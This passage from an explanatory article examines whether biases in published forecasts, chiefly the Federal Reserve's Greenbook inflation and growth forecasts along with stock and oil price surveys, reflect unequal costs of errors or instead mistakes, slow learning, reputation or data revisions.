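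- Someone may transform the forecast. The logarithm of a mean forecast is higher than the mean of the logarithm, by an amount that depends on the spread. If demand is lognormal, the mean is the 0.60 quantile when the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the 0.69 quantile when it is 1.

A researcher who uses data published or revised after the forecast as instruments may mistake the forecaster's ignorance of those data for a preference.

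A plain mistake can also look like a changing preference. Schmidt and colleagues show this for a forecaster who reports the mean of a normal autoregression but has the wrong coefficients. In the earlier example, the shop's mean demand is 40 plus 0.6 times last week's demand. Suppose that the forecaster wants to report the mean but uses 20 plus 0.8 times last week's demand. The forecast is then right after a week with demand of 100, 4 units too high after 120 and 4 too low after 80. With a standard deviation of 10, these forecasts are the 0.50, 0.66 and 0.34 quantiles. They fit the following formula exactly:

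level = Phi(-2 + 0.02 × last week's demand)

With last week's demand as the state variable, the J-test would not reject rationality, however large the sample. The researcher would report that the forecaster is rational and that shortages cost the forecaster about twice as much as surpluses after a busy week, and half as much after a slow one. With a constant alpha, the test would reject this forecaster in a large enough sample, but it would also reject one whose costs really did change this way. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs information about the costs themselves, which is why Elliott and colleagues called for data on what forecast errors of different signs and sizes cost.

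## Do published forecasts show deliberate caution or mistakes?

Researchers have inferred costs in this way from several kinds of published forecasts, often those of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its staff forecast inflation, output growth and unemployment before each policy meeting in a document long called the Greenbook, which the bank releases about five years later.

### Inflation forecasts before and after 1979

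In 2000 Christina and David Romer concluded that the staff's inflation forecasts were unbiased. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, found that two opposite biases had cancelled out. Until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, the staff usually forecast too little inflation. From then until 1998, when the data end, they usually forecast too much, by about half a percentage point. (The journal version appeared in 2008 under the name Capistrán.)

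He attributes this to a change in which error the bank considered worse. He describes a central bank that sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target. If inflation above the target is the worse error, the bank keeps expected inflation somewhat below the target, which makes its forecast higher than expected inflation. On this account, the bank considered low inflation worse before Volcker. This is plausible because policymakers then believed that higher inflation could permanently reduce unemployment.

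Capistrán Carmona assumed quad-quad loss and used the method of Elliott and colleagues to estimate alpha, the weight on under-prediction. For 1979 to 1998, he had 76 quarters of forecasts made one to four quarters ahead. The estimated alpha was 0.80 (standard error 0.05), so the bank's loss from under-predicting inflation was four times its loss from over-predicting it. For the earlier period, he had only 41 quarters of forecasts, made one and two quarters ahead. The estimated alpha was 0.25 (standard error 0.11), so the loss from under-prediction was a third of the loss from over-prediction. The J-test did not reject rationality in either period.

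The later estimate is fairly precise, but the evidence that the forecasts are rational is weaker than it looks, because in the study's simulations with 100 forecasts, the J-test could not detect some misuses of information when alpha was 0.8. The study used several instruments to guard against this.

He also reports that the errors after 1979 were related to the spread of opinion among professional forecasters. Asymmetric loss would produce such a relation, because the best shift grows with uncertainty. But he left the constant out of this regression. The spread is always positive, so even a fixed bias of half a point would have given a nonzero coefficient.

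### Growth and unemployment

The Federal Reserve's growth forecasts seem to need a more complicated loss function. In 2005 Patton and Timmermann proposed approximating the slope of the loss with connected straight segments, whose steepness can depend on the outcome as well as the error. Researchers can estimate these segments from the same kind of conditions they use to estimate a single alpha. In their 2007 article on unknown loss, Patton and Timmermann rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were optimal under a loss that depended only on the error. The forecasts were consistent with optimality if over-predicting growth produced a larger loss than under-predicting it, especially when growth was low.

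Such costs are plausible, since a central bank that misses a recession may act too late. But they are hard to verify, because growth forecasts are mostly too high when growth turns out to be low. Chang (2018), in *The Fed's Asymmetric Forecast Errors*, found that in quarters with below-trend growth, the Fed staff's one-quarter-ahead forecasts had been too high more than 75 per cent of the time. Part of this pattern would appear whatever the forecaster's costs. For example, a shop that always forecasts demand of 100 over-predicts in every week when demand is below 100.

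Chang found that the staff were only slightly more likely to under-predict growth than to over-predict it in above-trend quarters. So unless below-trend quarters were uncommon, the staff must have over-predicted more often than they under-predicted overall. That would be surprising if over-predictions were the costlier error, although a few large under-predictions could still have made the average forecast too low.

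In *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) studied one-quarter-ahead forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment together, from March 1967 to December 2011. Their tests showed that the asymmetry changed at Volcker's appointment and again in January 1984, about when the American economy became calmer. They left out the years in between because that period was too short and volatile. The table gives their quad-quad estimates converted to alpha, with a separate loss for each variable.

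| Forecast | March 1967 to October 1979 | January 1984 to December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Output growth | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The standard errors are roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so the later inflation estimate and the earlier growth estimate are consistent with equal costs. After 1984 the staff seem to have been cautious about the real economy instead, forecasting too little growth and too much unemployment. The J-test did not reject rationality in either period.

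The later inflation estimate is well below Capistrán Carmona's 0.80. Caunedo and colleagues attribute the difference to the early 1980s, when inflation may simply have fallen faster than the staff anticipated. But their data also run to a later date, use revised inflation figures and cover only one horizon. The results also differ at longer horizons. Capistrán Carmona's alpha rises slightly with the horizon, while Caunedo and colleagues find that the inflation loss becomes more symmetric at four quarters.

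They also estimated a loss in which the three errors interact. Write ‖e‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The loss is then

L = ‖e‖² + ‖e‖ × (t1 e1 + t2 e2 + t3 e3)

A positive t means that under-predicting that variable gives a larger loss than over-predicting it by the same amount. With only one variable, the loss is quad-quad with alpha = (1 + t)/2. Over the full sample, the t for unemployment was 0.32 when each variable had its own loss and 0.03 when the errors interacted. Caunedo and colleagues conclude that the unemployment loss is virtually symmetric once they account for the other variables' errors.

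This conclusion is doubtful, because t multiplies the combined size of all three errors. Suppose that the growth forecast is 2 points off, the inflation forecast is exact and the unemployment forecast is 0.15 points off. With t = 0.03 for unemployment and zero for the others, the unemployment error adds 0.0315 to the loss if the forecast was too low and 0.0135 if it was too high, a ratio of 2.3. With a separate loss for unemployment and t = 0.32, the ratio is 1.9. The parameter is smaller in the joint loss mainly because growth errors are larger than unemployment errors, so its size is weak evidence on whether the bank's costs are symmetric.

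### Share prices and oil

Financial forecasters have clearer reasons for unequal costs, since their employers may trade on the forecasts. Aretz, Bartram and Pope (2011), in *Asymmetric loss functions and the rationality of expected stock returns*, examined individual forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, from the Livingston survey. When they assumed that all forecasters shared one asymmetric loss function, they still strongly rejected rationality. When they let the loss function vary between forecasters, they found that preferences differed significantly, and they often could no longer reject rationality.

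Economists at different firms may well have different costs. But a separate alpha for each person also absorbs that person's average mistake, and a test on one person's forecasts has less power than a test on everyone's. One check would be to estimate each alpha from the first half of a forecaster's record and see whether it predicts the bias in the second half.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Oil Price Forecasting under Asymmetric Loss*, studied three-month-ahead oil price forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. They kept the 25 forecasters who answered in all 33 quarters from late 2002 to late 2010. The average forecast was too low about 70 per cent of the time. Under lin-lin loss, the estimated alphas ranged from about 0.14 to 0.24, which would make over-prediction three to six times as costly as under-prediction. With 33 forecasts each, an alpha of 0.2 has a standard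 error of about 0.07, so the differences between forecasters could be due to chance.

For individual forecasters, the J-test did not reject rationality under lin-lin loss, but it did under quad-quad loss when the instruments included the last oil price. When Pierdzioch and colleagues pooled all 825 forecasts and used that instrument, the test also rejected rationality under lin-lin loss. This suggests that the individual samples were too small to reveal the departure from rationality. However, the forecasters faced the same price surprises, so the pooled forecasts are far from independent.

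The oil price rose from about 26 dollars a barrel in 2002 to about 140 in 2008, and a forecaster who always expected the current price to continue would have under-predicted for most of that time. Pierdzioch and colleagues also suggest that forecasters may have feared the collapse of a bubble. Such a fear can produce a low estimate of alpha even when over-prediction and under-prediction are equally costly. Suppose the price will rise by 10 dollars with probability 0.9 and fall by 50 with probability 0.1. The mean change is a rise of 4 dollars, so a forecaster with squared-error loss will predict a 4-dollar rise and be too low nine times out of ten. A researcher who assumed lin-lin loss would estimate an alpha of 0.1 from such forecasts.

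### Inflation since 2021

Forecasts made during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 were far too low, the opposite of the Federal Reserve's errors after 1979. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, examined the International Monetary Fund's inflation forecasts for many economies from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. Looking back at the errors of 2021, they point to an unexpectedly strong recovery in demand, strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and tight labour markets. In advanced economies, the errors were also larger where governments had announced larger fiscal packages in 2020. The forecasters knew about those packages, so they may have used the information inefficiently, but Koch and Noureldin caution that the result depends on a few large economies.

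In 2025 the Chicago Fed compared the inflation projections of policymakers, professional forecasters and households. Households were much less accurate than professionals before the pandemic but have been more accurate since. This remained true after the comparison allowed for households' tendency to expect higher inflation than professionals do. The Chicago Fed warns that it judged all the projections with hindsight.

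*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that, despite large recent errors, the Bank of England's inflation forecasts clearly beat simple time-series models and were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. It also recommends evaluation methods that remain valid when the evaluator is wrong about the central bank's loss function.

These recent studies mostly compare accuracy and look for causes, while the main estimates of asymmetry still come from older data. One obstacle is that the Federal Reserve publishes its staff forecasts after a five-year delay, so those from the inflation surge are only beginning to become public. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) studies policymakers' own projections, measuring errors from the midpoint of the range in which most of them lie. That midpoint combines projections from people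 who may have different costs, so it may not be optimal for any of them.

The surge will also make any new estimate hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster had 76 quarters of errors averaging one point in size, with a quad-quad alpha of 0.80. If seven quarters of under-prediction by three points follow, alpha falls to 0.63 and the implied cost ratio drops from 4 to 1.7, even if the forecaster's costs have not changed. In 2026 the Dallas Fed asked whether Federal Reserve or private forecasters do better in calm periods, not just during large shocks such as the pandemic. Calm periods are also better for detecting deliberate caution, because a preference for it should still be visible then.

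### Explanations that need no unequal costs

A forecaster may update too slowly. Suppose new information raises the shop's mean demand from 100 to 112, but the forecaster moves only halfway, to 106. The revision is +6, and the error then averages +6. If forecasters update too slowly, the average error should therefore have the same sign as the latest revision.

Asymmetric loss predicts no such relation when uncertainty is constant, and usually predicts the opposite relation when uncertainty changes. If the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, the shop raises its forecast by 6.7 units and its errors then average -13.5. If the costs were reversed, it would lower its forecast by 6.7 units and its errors would average +13.5.

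Koch and Noureldin found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasters revised too little when new information arrived, which supports the explanation that they update slowly. Correlation between successive errors is less informative, because asymmetric loss can produce it too. *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations* (Timmermann and Capistrán, 2006) shows that unequal costs can also make forecasters disagree more when inflation is high or variable. For example, under lin-lin loss with a standard deviation of 10, the forecasts of two people with costs of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 differ by 13.5 units, and doubling the standard deviation doubles the gap. However, people with different information may also disagree more in uncertain times.

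Forecasts may also be biased because forecasters need time to learn about a change in the economy. A bias caused by slow learning would follow the change and then fade, whereas a bias caused by unequal costs would last as long as the costs and the uncertainty do. Capistrán Carmona rejects the learning explanation because the bias in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts changed sign suddenly in 1979 and then lasted almost 20 years.

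This argument is not decisive, because learning can take decades. If inflation averages 6 per cent for ten years and 3 per cent thereafter, a forecaster who always predicts the average of all past inflation will still predict 4 per cent twenty years after the change, one point too high. Real forecasters give more weight to recent data, so their bias should fade faster. The bias may also have been shorter than Capistrán Carmona supposed, because Caunedo and colleagues obtained a nearly symmetric estimate for the years after 1984. One of his tests on four-quarter-ahead forecasts suggested a second break at the end of 1985.

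The change of sign in 1979 also came shortly before inflation began to fall. Economists underestimated the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation in the 1960s and 1970s and overestimated it in the 1990s. These mistakes would make inflation forecasts too low in the first period and too high in the second, as a change in costs would. Capistrán Carmona replies that the staff could have corrected such a bias by looking at their past errors.

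Research on households also supports the learning explanation. In 2022 Goodspeed compared the inflation forecasts of professional economists and consumers in American surveys dating back to the 1960s or earlier. The professionals were more accurate overall, but only because of periods when inflation was low and stable. When inflation was high or changing course, consumers were more accurate, and their forecasts passed tests of rationality. Costs alone could explain this pattern only if the professionals' costs changed whenever inflation did.

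Reputation gives forecasters a different reason to report something other than their best estimate. They may gain more from being right when everyone else is wrong than from being right along with the rest. A forecaster with this incentive will exaggerate any difference from the consensus, whereas one with unequal costs shifts the forecast in the same direction whatever others say.

Pierdzioch and colleagues tested whether forecasters in the oil survey exaggerated their differences from the consensus. Their statistic averages how often a forecast above the consensus exceeds the outcome and how often a forecast below the consensus falls short of it. A constant bias raises one frequency and lowers the other, so the average stays at one half. It was above one half for all 25 forecasters, as expected if they exaggerated. Forecasters with higher values also tended to have lower alphas, with a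 correlation of -0.51, so reputation may explain some of the estimated asymmetry in oil forecasts. But the exaggeration may not be deliberate, because forecasters who are overconfident about their own information would produce the same pattern.

Finally, some apparent bias comes from revisions to the official figures. Bias from this source will depend on which version of the data a researcher uses, but there is no reason to expect this of bias from unequal costs. For one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts made before 1975, Capistrán Carmona estimates a bias of 0.72 points against early figures and 1.70 against fully revised ones. More than half of the larger number therefore reflects revisions made after the forecast. The over-prediction after 1979 varies less, from 0.53 points with early figures to 0.71 with revised ones.

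Caunedo and colleagues used revised figures in their main estimates. When they used the first published figures instead, the full-sample asymmetry for inflation changed sign, though it was close to zero both times. The choice of figures can matter more for growth. Croushore (2024) compares two versions of American growth figures from 1971 to 2019 and finds a quarter in which they differ by more than six percentage points.

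### Whose costs would they be?

The evidence that many published forecasts have been biased is much stronger than the evidence that the forecasters intended the bias. Even where one alpha is consistent with all the instruments under the J-test, slow learning or a lasting mistake can often produce similar errors. A more flexible loss function does not solve this problem. In *Evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the Greenbook's Loss Function*, Lee and Wang (2018) let the Federal Reserve's asymmetry vary over time, which makes it easier to fit changing mistakes as well as changing costs.

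For the Federal Reserve, it is also unclear whose costs the estimates describe. Capistrán Carmona's model treats the forecaster and the policymaker as one, but the staff prepare the Greenbook before the policy committee decides, and Caunedo and colleagues note that the Greenbook does not necessarily reflect the committee's views. Staff who wanted to protect policymakers from high inflation might raise their forecasts, or they might report the mean and leave the caution to the committee.

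Forecasters may be cautious for reasons other than unequal costs. Caunedo and colleagues cite an argument by Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent that policymakers who distrust their models may deliberately forecast a bad case. We cannot tell from the forecast alone whether they gave the bad case extra weight or had unequal costs.

None of these studies measures the costs directly, the way Cain and Janssen did by questioning their estate agent. The closest evidence for the Federal Reserve is a recollection by Alan Blinder, its vice-chairman in the mid-1990s, which Capistrán Carmona quotes to support asymmetric costs. Blinder wrote that a central bank takes "far more political heat" for raising interest rates early to prevent inflation than for lowering them early to prevent unemployment. That would make over-predicting inflation more costly than under-predicting it, but Capistrán Carmona estimated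 the opposite for the years when Blinder was there.
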